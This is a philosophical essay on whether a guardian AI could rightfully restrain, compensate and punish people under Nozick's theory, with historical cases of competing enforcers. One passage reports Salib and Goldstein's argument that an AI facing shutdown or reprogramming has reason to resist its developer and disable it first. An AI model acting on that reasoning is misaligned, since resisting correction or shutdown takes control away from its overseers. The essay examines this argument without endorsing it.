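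Bans on developers could also protect the developers themselves. In the doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) argues that Nozick goes wrong by treating each risky act as a separate event in which one person endangers another, when in ordinary life everyone both creates risks and bears them. If the guardian stops ten companies, each loses its project but is safer from the other nine, and that safety may be most of the compensation it needs. Rabinowitz wants public rules to settle which risks people may impose, perhaps with democratic procedures for choosing who writes and enforces them.

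Nozick considers a trade of this kind, in which people let one another impose normal risks. He thinks separate payments for each risk would be fairer but enormously cumbersome to arrange. Rabinowitz's approach suits a general ban on strong AI better, provided the guardian's makers submit to the rules as well. If they kept a strong system for their own use, they would get the safety without giving anything up.

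### Governments that may not fight

A government that planned to conquer its neighbour has no claim to compensation when the guardian stops it, any more than the man with the revolver does. It also may not ask for money in return for not invading, since that would be a protection racket.

Other governments lose the means to defend themselves. The baseline for compensation is a country with an army that might or might not hold off an invader. Protection in kind could more than make up for the loss, because a guardian that reliably stopped invasions would defend the country better than its own army could and let it save most of its defence budget. Nozick would let the guardian's makers charge a poor country for this protection, up to what it used to spend on defence, so one that had relied on unpaid volunteers would pay nothing.

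Removing war as a last resort also changes every later bargain, even between countries that would never have fought, as a reader of the night-watchman post pointed out. Suppose two countries share a river worth 100 a year to whichever controls it. Each would have an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each the equivalent of 20 a year. Each can therefore expect 30 from fighting and won't accept less in negotiations, so they might settle on 50 each. Once the guardian forbids war, the upstream country can dam the river and keep everything without crossing a border or firing a shot, and the downstream country loses 50 a year.

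Whether anyone owes the state compensation depends on whether it had a right to the water. If it did, war was its last means of enforcing that right, and the guardian has disarmed it as the agency disarmed the woman with the boat. If it didn't, it has lost only the power to threaten people over water that wasn't its own. So the guardian's makers have to decide who is entitled to the river before they can work out the compensation.

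If the guardian bars a downstream country from using force against an upstream country that has dammed their river, protecting it from invasion wouldn't restore its water. The downstream country would need a court that could award it a share of the water, and a guardian willing to open the dam if the upstream country ignored the ruling. Nozick's protective agency does something similar when it punishes clients who violate an independent's rights. A guardian that stopped invasions and left everything else to diplomacy would still owe the downstream country compensation for its losses from the ban.

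Under Nozick's principle, the countries whose agreement is most needed for the night-watchman post are owed the least. The United States and China would lose a great deal of influence that rests on other countries' fear of their weapons, and the principle requires no compensation for that loss. They might well refuse to sign without some payment. That payment would be for their cooperation, so the makers shouldn't count it as compensation or let it reduce what they owe to weaker countries.

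### People who do not want to be watched

A biologist whom the guardian forbids to work without inspection is in roughly the epileptic's position. Compared with running her laboratory without inspection, she loses time, money and some secrecy. The guardian could compensate her in kind for most of this by inspecting at its own expense, at hours that suit her, and keeping her discoveries confidential.

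The principle of compensation covers only people who are forbidden to take risks. Most people a guardian watched would have no laboratory and nothing risky to be forbidden, so the principle doesn't apply to them. If the guardian searches the island woman's house or reads her letters, it crosses her boundary. On Nozick's account, paying afterwards is enough only for crossings that people don't fear, and he notes that people may fear humiliation and embarrassment even when sure of full payment. Surveillance can easily cause both. Where he would allow the search at all, he would require at least full compensation, so the woman has a stronger claim than the biologist.

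Compensation for someone the guardian prohibits is measured against the life she would have had without it. But if her own government would soon have started watching her anyway, the guardian's makers could argue that she has lost little. They would have an obvious interest in assuming the worst about her government, since that would reduce what they owe her. This is the problem of the rotting net, which Nozick left open.

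The makers could also say that she is already better off, because the guardian may have saved her from an engineered virus. Nozick's reply to a different argument, that people who benefit from a joint scheme must do their share, helps here. He imagines neighbours who take turns running a public address system that plays music and news to everyone. When your day comes, you have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but you may not think a year of them is worth a day of your time. Nozick denies that the others can oblige you to take your turn just by starting the scheme. Similarly, the woman may value the extra safety less than her privacy, and the makers can't settle the matter by protecting her first.

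Protection alone therefore wouldn't fully compensate her. Nozick's discussion of airport noise suggests a fuller remedy, in which the airport soundproofs nearby houses and then pays for any remaining loss in their value. Similarly, a guardian could search only for signs of weapons work, delete everything else immediately, and pay people for the remaining intrusion. If people would accept an average of $10 a year, paying 8 billion of them would cost $80 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output.

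Hardly anyone would go to court over $10. Nozick noticed the same problem with pollution that costs each person a few cents, and suggested letting any lawyer sue on behalf of the whole public and share out the award. Such suits might make the guardian's makers pay most people, if the guardian obeyed the court.

Some people would refuse any sum, so they could not be fully compensated. The makers could leave them unwatched and rely on inspecting laboratories and suppliers of dangerous materials. If the makers watched them anyway, Nozick's rules on compensation would not justify it. The makers would have to argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies overriding a right, and Nozick hoped to avoid the question of whether it does.

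## Whether people can hand the right to punish to a machine

The compensation that a guardian AI's makers would owe the people it restrains doesn't explain where the AI would get a right to use force. The powers of Nozick's agency are "merely the sum of the individual rights" that its clients transfer to it. Combining people's rights creates no new ones. If one islander may search the beach and another may search the cove, together they may search both, but not a house that neither may enter alone. A group would gain an extra power only if people had rights of the form "you may do this if 51 percent of the others agree", and Nozick denies that anyone does.

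If an AI runs the island's protection agency, every right it uses has to come from somebody on the island. For the AI to punish legitimately, its clients must have had a right to punish and must be able to transfer that right to something that isn't a person.

### Where the clients' right comes from

Locke thought that people who form a government hand over their natural power to punish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, he was disagreeing with Samuel Pufendorf, who held that punishment makes no sense without an established legal structure. If Pufendorf was right, the islanders had no right to punish, so they could not give one to their agency by contract, whether people or an AI ran it.

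Simmons (1991) sides with Locke in *Locke and the right to punish*. Class notes from Pomona College on Simmons describe two sources for the right in Locke. Everyone has a right to preserve mankind, and punishing criminals helps to do that. A criminal also forfeits his rights against the kinds of harm that punishment inflicts. Simmons prefers forfeiture, because the right to preserve mankind would not explain why people may punish crimes that don't threaten mankind's survival, such as stealing a boat.

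If the right to punish exists to preserve people, a machine that deters thieves serves its purpose. The view that offenders forfeit their claim against punishment seems to leave even more room for machines, since a thief without that claim can hardly complain about who punishes him. But Rosebury, in a paper on offenders' forfeited rights, argues that even if a man has no reasonable complaint, it doesn't follow that we are justified in punishing him. According to Pomona College's *Waldron on Locke* (2014), Jeremy Waldron thinks many of Locke's remarks about the treatment of criminals make sense only if criminals keep some rights. One such remark is that a penalty should follow what "calm reason and conscience" dictate, and a thief could argue that a machine has no conscience.

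Locke's best-known argument for a natural right to punish is that governments punish foreigners. Simmons objects that Locke could have explained this by the foreigners' tacit consent, and that a state with a natural right to punish would not need its citizens to give it one. According to notes from Pomona College, the second point is true but not a problem, since the state would have the same right as everyone else.

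The clients' signatures would then serve instead to stop the clients from punishing people themselves. Mendlow (2022), in *On the State's Exclusive Right to Punish*, reports Simmons's conclusion that a state's right to punish would be exclusive only if all its citizens had voluntarily transferred theirs. If 950 of the 1,000 islanders have signed up, the agency may punish thieves, but the signatures don't entitle it to stop the other 50 from punishing thieves too.

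### One right each, or one right together

Nozick thinks the victim of a theft should choose who collects compensation, because the thief owes it to her and she is more likely to accept the result if she chose the collector. The thief doesn't owe her his punishment, so she has no special authority over it. But if anyone may punish and a man kills two people, their families might race to execute him. Nozick therefore considers whether everyone holds the right to punish together, so that people must act jointly or appoint someone. He notes that it would be the only right held this way in the state of nature, and that people would need some way to decide before any government existed.

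Suppose each islander individually holds the right to punish. The agency's 950 rights carry no more authority than the woman's one, because each is a complete liberty to punish the thief. But the total punishment must not exceed what he deserves, so whoever punishes him fully leaves no punishment for the others to impose. An AI that convicted and punished thieves within an hour would always act first. It could end private punishment without prohibiting it, and the principle of compensation, which applies to prohibitions, would not require its owners to compensate anyone. The independents could still add to a sentence that was too light, and the agency would have to allow this or go back to prohibiting private punishment.

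If the islanders hold the right to punish jointly and must agree unanimously, the thief can veto his own punishment. Majority rule would avoid this, but it requires a right of exactly the form that Nozick says nobody has. He concludes only that the agency has the best claim to punish, because it would preempt just the 50 people who never authorized it, while the woman acting alone would preempt 999.

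By this comparison, a guardian AI set up by the United States and China would have a weaker claim. Even if all their citizens had authorized it, it would preempt the right to punish held by almost four-fifths of humanity. A human court backed by most other countries would have a greater entitlement to punish than the AI.

### Defence, prevention, restitution and punishment

People already use machines such as locks to defend themselves, and the law has long limited how they may do so. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The court relied on the rule that an owner may not do through a device what he could not do in person. This is close to Nozick's premise that an agency has only its clients' rights. On this view, a client can also use an AI to exert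 whatever force she could rightly use against an attacker herself.

Anyone may defend a stranger, so an AI guardian could rightfully stop a massacre even if it had no clients. The right would belong to its makers, who would exercise it through the AI. Nozick leaves open, however, whether others may defend a follower of Gandhi by means that the follower morally rejects.

Prevention is a harder case than punishment. "Preventive restraint" is Nozick's term for any restriction meant to lower the risk that people will violate others' rights. It includes curfews, weekly reports to an official, and locking up a man because he is unusually likely to commit a crime. Nozick can't condemn all of it, because a ban on private punishment is itself a precaution. He holds that nobody may restrain a person in advance if the harm depends on that person's later decision to do wrong. If the harm will follow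 without such a decision, restraint may be legitimate, provided those who impose it compensate the person for the disadvantage. He thinks compensating people for preventive detention would be almost impossible, except perhaps by housing them in a guarded area with resort hotels.

The owners of an AI that forecast crimes accurately would be tempted to treat people as mechanisms. Suppose it gives a man a 95 percent chance of trying to make a lethal virus next year. He hasn't yet decided to, so no client may lock him up, and a client therefore can't authorize her AI to do it. Under Nozick's distinction between dangers that depend on someone's further wrong choice and dangers that don't, a guardian AI has more freedom to act against other machines. Once someone switches on an ASI with unknown goals, disaster may follow without any person making another wrong choice. But an ASI that itself counted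 as someone who could choose would have the same protection as the man.

The right to restitution is the easiest to hand over, because the victim may pick anyone to collect. If a woman whose boat was stolen appoints the AI, it can fetch the boat or debit the thief's account. Nozick suggests that in the state of nature a victim whose agent recovers too little may perhaps send another. No verdict is final there, and a man who thinks a second claim unjust can resist it. Courts usually forbid second prosecutions because one conviction settles the matter. If nobody could resist the AI, its verdicts would be just as final, so the people it accused would need the same rule.

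Punishment does not stop or repair the harm being punished. Locke wanted it to deter future harms, which a machine can do. But many philosophers think that punishment must also condemn, and the case against handing it to a machine depends largely on that requirement.

### Tool, agent or holder of rights

Suppose a client has recovered his stolen net, and the thief should also pay $200 as punishment. If the client decides that the thief is guilty and sets the sum, and the AI only moves the money, then the client has punished the thief and has not given the AI the right to punish.

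Suppose instead that the client has told the AI to protect his rights, and the AI decides who is guilty, whether to show mercy and how much to take. The AI is then an agent with discretion, like a lawyer with broad instructions. The more it decides, the harder it is to call the punishment the client's own. Dorfman and Harel make a similar point about contractors who rely on their own judgment. The guardian in the night-watchman post would have the same discretion wherever its specification was unclear.

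The AI might also punish the thief in its own name, on Locke's view that everyone has the right to punish. It would then need no clients to give it that right. But Locke derived the right from the equality of creatures of the same species and rank, and a machine doesn't obviously count as one of them. If it did, the AI would have no better claim to punish than any islander, and its equality would presumably mean that the agency could not own it.

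### Who does the blaming

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) says that punishment is intentionally burdensome and also expresses condemnation. A parking ticket is a penalty, not a punishment, because it can deter people without condemning them. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who gives condemnation the largest role, argues that punishment should try to persuade the offender to recognise and repent his wrong. He sees the burden as a kind of secular penance that focuses the offender's attention on what he did and serves as an apology to the victim.

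An AI may lack the standing to reproach anyone, even though it could probably write a more persuasive reproach than most judges. A burglar has no standing to lecture a thief, even if everything he says is true. Bennett (2021), in *The Authority of Moral Oversight*, argues that a state that censures wrongdoers claims more than a right to rule and to be obeyed, and that its legitimacy depends on whether it can justify that larger claim. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019), in *Injustice and the right to punish*, argue that injustice can undermine a state's standing to blame offenders. An AI that nobody can rob, and that takes no part in the islanders' life together, would have trouble showing that it ever had such standing.

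The AI could be said to only deliver the islanders' condemnation, as a clerk reads out a jury's verdict, if people reached the verdict or at least considered it. But if the AI has decided 10,000 cases that nobody read, it is doubtful that anyone has blamed those thieves.

Critics of Duff say that a court could condemn a crime through the conviction alone. If so, islanders could hear the evidence and convict, while the AI collects the fine or guards the cell. People would still do the condemning, though they could try far fewer cases than an AI could. Other critics think a liberal state should not take such an intrusive interest in its citizens' characters, and they may see a protector that can't reproach anybody as an improvement.

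### Acting for moral reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object even to autonomous weapons that always choose the right targets. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins a just war against them. He kills only enemy soldiers he may lawfully kill, yet something seems wrong with sending him. They argue that a machine would also fail to act for good reasons, though it would not act for bad ones as he does.

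This objection has little force against defence. Someone saved from drowning has no complaint if the lifeguard was thinking about her wages, or if an automatic barrier kept him from falling in. The objection has more force against discretionary punishment. A thief who took a boat to reach a dying relative wants someone to see why that matters, and an AI might only have learned that judges reduce such sentences. But human judges also sometimes reduce sentences without thinking about the reasons, and the thief gets the same sentence either way.

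Reasons also matter in practice. The racist soldier is safe to employ only while the people he hates are legitimate targets. Similarly, an AI that copied good verdicts without regard for what made them good might judge badly in cases unlike those it learned from. A system that tracked moral reasons closely enough in new cases would remove this worry about reliability, and it would also make it harder to be sure that machines can't act for moral reasons.

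### Somebody to answer for mistakes

If the AI jails an innocent man for a year, who is responsible? Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raises this question about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, that the commanding officer didn't choose the target, and that nobody can punish the machine because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so armies should not use such weapons.

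In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher thinks most people want to punish someone when a serious wrong has been done. If robots do more of the harm and neither they nor their makers deserve the blame, people may lose faith in the law or pick a scapegoat.

The agency's owners could partly close the gap by agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever the AI does, as the law often makes a dog's owner pay for its bites. That would compensate the jailed man and make the owners answerable for their choices, including how much they tested the AI and how much discretion they gave it. If they had been careful, though, punishing them for the mistake would be the scapegoating that Danaher fears.

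Human courts leave the same gap in responsibility, because honest juries convict innocent people and nobody goes to prison for it. Sparrow's condition therefore seems too strict for a court. But a prisoner's family can usually demand an explanation from officials, and voters can replace those officials. A guardian AI might outlast everyone who built it, and then people could question only the guardian.

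### Companies, cameras and guardians that never punish

Defenders of delegation point out that states punish people and companies discipline their staff, although neither is a human being. The philosopher Douglas Husak, whom Mendlow answers, argues that schools, sports leagues and employers may all impose stigmatizing sanctions on people who wrong them. But these bodies act through people who can blame an offender, refuse an order or resign. The comparison therefore shows that a punisher needn't be a single human being, but it is weak evidence that a body with no human beings in it could punish.

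Mendlow also limits what such bodies may do on their own behalf. Suppose someone maliciously runs another driver off the road, breaking her arm and your mailbox. You may sanction him for the mailbox, but it is doubtful that you may sanction him for her arm. Likewise, the island's agency could expel a client whose thefts damaged its business, but that damage would not entitle it to punish him for robbing the woman. Mendlow suggests that only a state may impose sanctions that would ordinarily invade people's rights, such as imprisonment.

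Traffic cameras already fine people, though they have no moral reasons or standing. But a speeding fine can be a penalty without condemnation, so the example supports letting a machine charge $50 for mooring in the wrong place, but not letting one sentence murderers. The agency could call a prison term a penalty and drop the condemnation, but that would treat murder like a parking violation, and the victim's family could reasonably feel that the agency had not taken the wrong seriously.

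The most convincing reply is that a guardian AI needn't punish anyone. The AI in the night-watchman post would destroy an invader's weapons without hurting the soldiers, and Forethought's guardians are meant for harms where punishment would come too late. A guardian that caught someone releasing a virus could seize the material, detain him and hand him to a human court. It would need only the powers of defence and prevention, which are much easier to pass to a machine. If it stopped almost all such attacks, there would also be less need for punishment to deter them.

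Nozick justifies the protection agency's ban on unreliable punishment by appeal to its clients' right to resist such punishment, and resisting is a form of defence. So an AI could enforce the ban without having any right to punish. It would have to stop a woman on her way to punish a client, rather than punish her afterwards, and human judges would then have to hear her case.

But a human court may be unwilling to act, especially when the accused controls it. If a guardian stopped a dictator's massacre and left him to his own judges, he would probably go free. In Locke's theory, countries are in a state of nature with one another, so foreign courts could try him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Alex Tuckness reads Locke as limiting this, since governments are supposed to use their power to punish for their own citizens' benefit. An international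 court with judges from many countries would suit the case better, and the guardian could deliver the dictator to it.

### Legal rights for AI systems

No legal system currently treats an AI as a person that could hold a client's rights. Kolt notes that AI agents still act in ways that comply with the law or break it. California's and New York's frontier AI laws refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kolt expects agents to make contracts and perhaps go to court. For example, an agent that bought market data for a startup might sue if the seller didn't deliver.

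In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose preventing a war between humans and AIs by giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which corporations already have. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has every reason to shut it down or reprogram it if their goals differ. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that if the two could trade, the long-run gains would be worth more to each than a victory.

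With these rights, the island's AI could itself be the protective agency. The 950 clients could contract with it directly, and it could compensate the wrongly jailed man from its own property. This would do little for his family's wish to see someone blamed. It also would not settle whether the AI may punish, because a company that supplies prison guards can already make contracts, own property and sue, but may not imprison anyone on its own authority.

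Salib and Goldstein don't think humans and AIs could simply agree not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. A protection contract with an AI that nobody could overpower has a similar weakness. A client could sue the AI for punishing him unjustly and might win, but the court would have to rely on the AI to carry out the judgment.

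## Whether competing protective agencies end in monopoly: the historical record

A client whom an AI agency had punished unjustly would be more likely to get redress if a rival agency were strong enough to force the first to provide it. Nozick thought competition in protection would end with one dominant agency or one allied system, so he expected no such rival to last. Rothbard and other anarchists expected many agencies to go on competing. Both sides argue mostly from how sensible people would behave, but people have bought, sold or seized protection in places where governments were weak or absent.

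The evidence from these places bears mainly on the strong reading of Nozick's argument. The weak reading requires a possible route to a state, and no historical case could show that there isn't one. The useful questions about each place are whether one enforcer became dominant, how, and whether the people it protected could still leave it.

### Iceland's chieftains

From about 930 until the 1260s, Iceland had courts and a parliament but no king, army or police. The economist David Friedman, an anarcho-capitalist, made it the best-known example of private law enforcement in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979). A man who won a lawsuit had to enforce the verdict himself or find others to help him. A victim too weak to pursue a powerful offender could give or sell his claim to someone stronger. Friedman estimated that even in the last, most violent fifty years, the rate of killing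 was about the same as the US murder rate when he wrote.

Chieftains were the nearest thing to protective agencies. A chieftaincy was a bundle of rights, such as voting in the law-making council and choosing the men who judged cases, and its owner could sell it or give it away. Each farmer declared before witnesses which chieftain he followed, and he could switch to another at a set time. Chieftains therefore had to be energetic and charismatic to keep their followers, as the historian Sverrir Jakobsson (2016) explains in *From Charismatic Power to State Power*.

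Few people had this choice, however. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, reports that about 4,560 farmers had full rights in the early twelfth century, out of some 60,000 Icelanders. Most of the others belonged to a farmer's household and had to follow whichever chieftain he followed, so a servant whose master had wronged him had no chieftain of his own to turn to. Even a farmer needed special permission to choose a chieftain outside his own quarter of the country, and tenants, whose number historians dispute, came under pressure to follow their landlord.

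In *History*, a survey of medieval Iceland, the historian Haki Antonsson writes that a handful of families held most of the chieftaincies by the beginning of the thirteenth century, and three men held them all by the late 1250s. Much of the early consolidation happened as families intermarried, made alliances, and took over from chieftains who had retired to monasteries or chosen careers in the Church. Farmers more often came under a new chieftain because their chieftaincy changed hands than because they left a weak chieftain for a strong one, as Nozick imagined the clients of protective agencies doing.

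Some steps toward monopoly were harder to excuse. Around 1190 a chieftain named Guðmundr Þorvaldsson, who had acquired two chieftaincies in the north, abolished his district's spring assembly, where the local courts met, saying he wanted to avoid conflict there. By 1220 a few families controlled most of Iceland, and Jakobsson describes them collecting tolls of sheep and cheese from the farmers. The farmers' right to switch chieftains was of little use where one lord held every chieftaincy in the region.

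From 1235 the lords fought one another in earnest. In 1241 agents of Gizur Þorvaldsson killed Snorri Sturluson, a chieftain and famous writer, after the king of Norway had accused Snorri of treachery. A few years later Gizur and his main rival sailed to Norway to have the king settle their differences. According to Jakobsson, it was clear from 1250 that no lord could rule Iceland without the king's support. Between 1262 and 1264 the chieftains and farmers accepted the king's rule, region by region. They agreed to pay him taxes, and he guaranteed transport and trade with the island. New law codes soon outlawed almost all private prosecution and feuding.

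Iceland ended up with one dominant enforcer, but only after more than 300 years and the involvement of a foreign king. How much the king mattered depends partly on how many chieftaincies there were, which historians dispute. The old laws provide for 39. Antonsson reports that Jón Viðar Sigurðsson counts 50 to 60 until the middle of the eleventh century and a steady decline afterwards, while Gunnar Karlsson thinks there were 36 to 39 for most of the period. If Sigurðsson is right, the concentration began well before the Church introduced its tithe in the 1090s and more than 150 years before leading chieftains started paying homage to the king, so neither can have started it. If Karlsson is right, a stable system lasted for centuries and broke down after outsiders became involved, which fits the anarchists' case better. Sigurðsson's higher count relies on sagas written down much later, and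 Karlsson doubts that they are good evidence of political change.

### England before the police

Eighteenth-century England had a strong state but no professional police. The victim of a theft usually had to find the thief and pay to prosecute him. Some victims hired thief-takers, who caught criminals for a fee or a reward. From the 1690s the government paid £40 for the conviction of a highwayman, which gave thief-takers a reason to frame innocent people, and some did.

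The most notorious thief-taker, Jonathan Wild, secretly directed many of London's thieves and sold the stolen goods back to their owners. He came close to a monopoly by sending his rivals, and thieves who disobeyed him, to the gallows, and he collected rewards for doing so. The authorities hanged him in 1725. His career resembles the rise of a dominant agency, but he got rid of his competitors by misusing the state's courts.

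Prosecution associations collected subscriptions and paid to pursue anyone who robbed a member. This solved a problem victims faced when they had to pay for a prosecution alone. Suppose it costs a farmer £10 to prosecute a horse thief, and the thief's removal is worth £2 a year to him and to each of nine neighbours. Over a year the ten would gain £20, but the farmer alone would lose £8, so he may let the thief go. Koyama's *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* (2012) describes the associations as clubs that combined insurance for members with deterrence that benefited everyone. They advertised rewards and sought new members in local newspapers. Friedman's *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* (1995) argues that deterrence could also be a private good, because thieves could avoid the members of an association that published their names.

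None of the hundreds of associations became dominant, and a member could leave by not renewing his subscription. They also had no reason to fight one another, because the king's judges heard the case when a member of one association accused a member of another. An association needed only enough money to bring a thief to court, whereas Nozick's agencies have to be as strong as their rivals.

Parliament rejected proposals for a national police force in the 1780s and didn't require every county to have police until 1856. Koyama (2014) concludes in *The law & economics of private prosecutions in industrial revolution England* that the associations were "partially successful" against crime in the meantime. This supports Warren's view that specialized services need not merge into full-service agencies, but it doesn't show whether judging and punishing can stay competitive too, because the state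 already had a monopoly on both.

### Somalia after 1991

In 1991 rebels drove out Somalia's dictator, Siad Barre, and no national government replaced him. Many Somalis relied on customary law, under which elders settle disputes and a man's relatives on his father's side must together pay compensation if he kills or injures someone, and share the compensation they receive if someone kills or injures him. These relatives do much of what a protective agency does, but a man is normally born into the group, and leaving it is difficult.

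In *Better off stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 indicators of development from the last years of Barre's government, 1985 to 1990, with the same indicators from 2000 to 2005, and found that nearly all had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 years to about 48, and infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births, but adult literacy and school enrolment fell.

The comparison shows that anarchy can be better than a very bad government, which is all Leeson's main claim requires. But civil war had begun in 1988, so the baseline includes some of the government's worst years. Vaccines and telephones were also spreading in countries that still had governments. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, in *Somalia after state collapse*, partly answer this by comparing Somalia with other African countries, and find that its relative economic performance improved while it was stateless.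 They warn, however, that all the data "should be treated with extreme caution".

Infant deaths don't measure who controlled the use of force, and Leeson's figures stop just before the most relevant event. In 2006 an alliance of Islamic courts with their own militias drove the warlords out of Mogadishu, the capital, and took over much of the south. Some of the city's businessmen had paid for the courts to get security. This looks like Nozick's federation of agencies, though the courts won their position by fighting. Ethiopia, with American support, invaded and overthrew them by the end of the year, so nobody knows how long their dominance would have lasted. Al-Shabaab, formerly the courts' youth militia, went on to tax and govern much of the rural south.

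Events in Somaliland, in the north-west, were closer to Nozick's peaceful process. Clan elders met for months in the town of Borama in 1993, chose a president and agreed on a government. But they founded that government deliberately, so it did not arise by an invisible-hand process, and they spoke for their clans without asking each member. Fighting broke out again the following year. Even so, Somaliland shows that rival armed groups can sometimes negotiate a common authority without a conqueror.

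### Armed groups as protectors in Congo and Medellín

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles down has reason to protect the people he robs. A roving bandit takes everything because he won't be back, whereas a "stationary bandit" takes only part, as a regular tax, and keeps other thieves away so that there will be something to tax next year.

Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested a similar idea in eastern Congo, where many armed groups operate. An earlier version of the study, *On the origin of states* (2015), covers 380 war-torn areas. He and his surveyors worked with village elders and households to find out which groups had been present in each place over time. He then looked at what happened when world demand for two minerals rose. The increases came from outside Congo, so the villagers and armed groups probably didn't cause them.

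Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When its price rose, armed groups settled at the mines, set up illicit customs posts and provided protection. Miners can easily hide gold, so taxing it at the mine doesn't work well. When demand for gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings and introduced taxes, administrations and illegal mining visas. By Sánchez de la Sierra's measures, people were better off when a militia or a Congolese army unit had settled among them.

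Such monopolies can arise much faster than Iceland's did, but armed men create them because they expect revenue, and the villagers never hire them. A villager can usually leave only by fleeing. He may be better off with the militia, but that doesn't give it a right to tax him, as Simmons shows by comparing it with an insurance company. Still, the militias provided some of the services that Nozick's agency sells, so people who care only about their revenue may sometimes protect others fairly well.

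Armed groups that protect people may also turn to plundering them. In 2009 an international military operation permanently stopped certain armed groups from taxing villages that they had administered and protected, and the groups began violently plundering those villages. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concludes that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only if their hold over the people they tax is secure for a long time. A later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, finds that plunder did not follow when the state negotiated with rebels, but that negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

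Medellín, Colombia, has police and courts, but hundreds of gangs also provide protection there. Each gang controls a small area, where it settles disputes and keeps order, often for a fee. If gangs fill a gap left by the state, as people often suppose, more policing and better services should push them out.

In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) doubt this. They interviewed the leaders of 30 criminal groups, who said that they governed mainly to protect their drug income. Police have less reason to enter an orderly neighbourhood, and loyal residents are less likely to inform on a gang. The leaders had reason to present themselves well, so Blattman and colleagues looked for other evidence. In 1987 the city redrew some of its internal borders, which left some blocks closer to state security forces than similar blocks nearby for the next three decades. The researchers found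 that gangs governed more where the state was closer, mostly in the neighbourhoods where they could earn the most from drugs. In a separate experiment, the city increased its services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, and the researchers saw no decrease in gang rule.

An anarcho-capitalist could find some support in this, since two enforcers have shared the same streets for decades and one improved its service when the other came closer. But the gangs were competing for loyalty to protect another business, and residents can't cancel their arrangement with a gang. They can call the police, at some risk, or move to another neighbourhood, where they will probably find another gang.

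### How well the cases fit either prediction

| Case | Did one enforcer become dominant? | How? | Could clients leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Yes, the king of Norway, after about 300 years | Marriages and alliances, then war and royal pressure | Farmers could at first, mostly within their quarter |
| England | No private one, but the state already was | Parliament later set up police forces | Members could leave an association, but nobody could leave the courts |
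| Somalia | Only in some regions | Negotiation in the north-west, militias in the south | Rarely, because people are born into their group |
| Eastern Congo | Yes, village by village | Armed force | Only by fleeing |
| Medellín | One gang in each area, beside a stronger state | Force and bargains between gangs | Only by moving, though they can call the police |

Nozick seems right that one enforcer usually dominates a small area, as happened in the Congolese villages, Medellín's neighbourhoods and, by the 1220s, Iceland's regions. This matches one of his three outcomes, in which a border separates the agencies. The cases give much weaker support to the prediction that one agency will come to dominate a whole country. Of these cases, that happened only in Iceland, where the last few lords did not merge peacefully and the eventual winner came from abroad.

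Rothbard replied that agencies would avoid fighting because it is expensive. Iceland is good evidence that this can hold for a long time, since 300 years is longer than most present-day states have existed, but also that it can eventually fail. The Icelandic lords killed one another even though they shared a language, a law and a parliament, and many were related by marriage. Jakobsson suggests that their regional power was unstable because it had no tradition or legal recognition behind it. If he is right, clearer rules about how a chieftain could acquire a region might have prevented some of the fighting.

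Iceland's chieftains had common courts by about 930, and Nozick counts agencies that accept a common court as one federal system, so he could also say that Iceland confirmed his prediction from the start. But those courts could not enforce their verdicts, and a strong man could often ignore them. If sharing such courts is enough for dominance, almost any peaceful society would count, and Nozick's prediction would be hard to test. The more interesting claim is that some body will come to decide which uses of force prevail, and in Iceland that took until the 1260s.

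None of the dominant enforcers followed Nozick's rules on risky procedures and compensation. The king of Norway came closest, because his officials took over prosecution when he ended private prosecution. But he ended it whether or not it was reliable, and Icelanders paid taxes for the system that replaced it. The armed groups in Congo charged people for protection they hadn't requested.

A clean test would require a territory with no state, where most people respected one another's rights, everyone could choose a protector, and no outside power interfered for several generations. Iceland comes nearest, but it had slaves in its early centuries, most adults could not choose their chieftain, and it was within reach of a king who wanted to rule it. In Somalia, the protectors emerged from a civil war, and foreign armies intervened. In Congo and Medellín, the enforcers were armed groups seeking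 revenue, so these cases show what happens when people don't follow Locke's moral law.

The choice of cases also skews the evidence. If a protection firm ever grew peacefully into a government, historians would probably classify the result as an ordinary state and study its constitution. People interested in anarchy tend to study places where protectors stayed separate or fought. Five cases can't show how often competition leads to monopoly, but they do show that monopoly can take centuries to develop and seldom arises peacefully.

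### What changes when the enforcer needs no soldiers

Iceland's lords needed people to fight for them and feed them. In the 1250s the king sent Þorgils Böðvarsson to take charge of the district of Borgarfjörðr, but he failed because the farmers there would not follow him. Gizur, whom the king later made an earl, was reluctant even to mention taxes to the farmers. This dependence helps explain why it took so long for anyone to control the whole country. An AI enforcer with its own machines and income would not need this kind of support.

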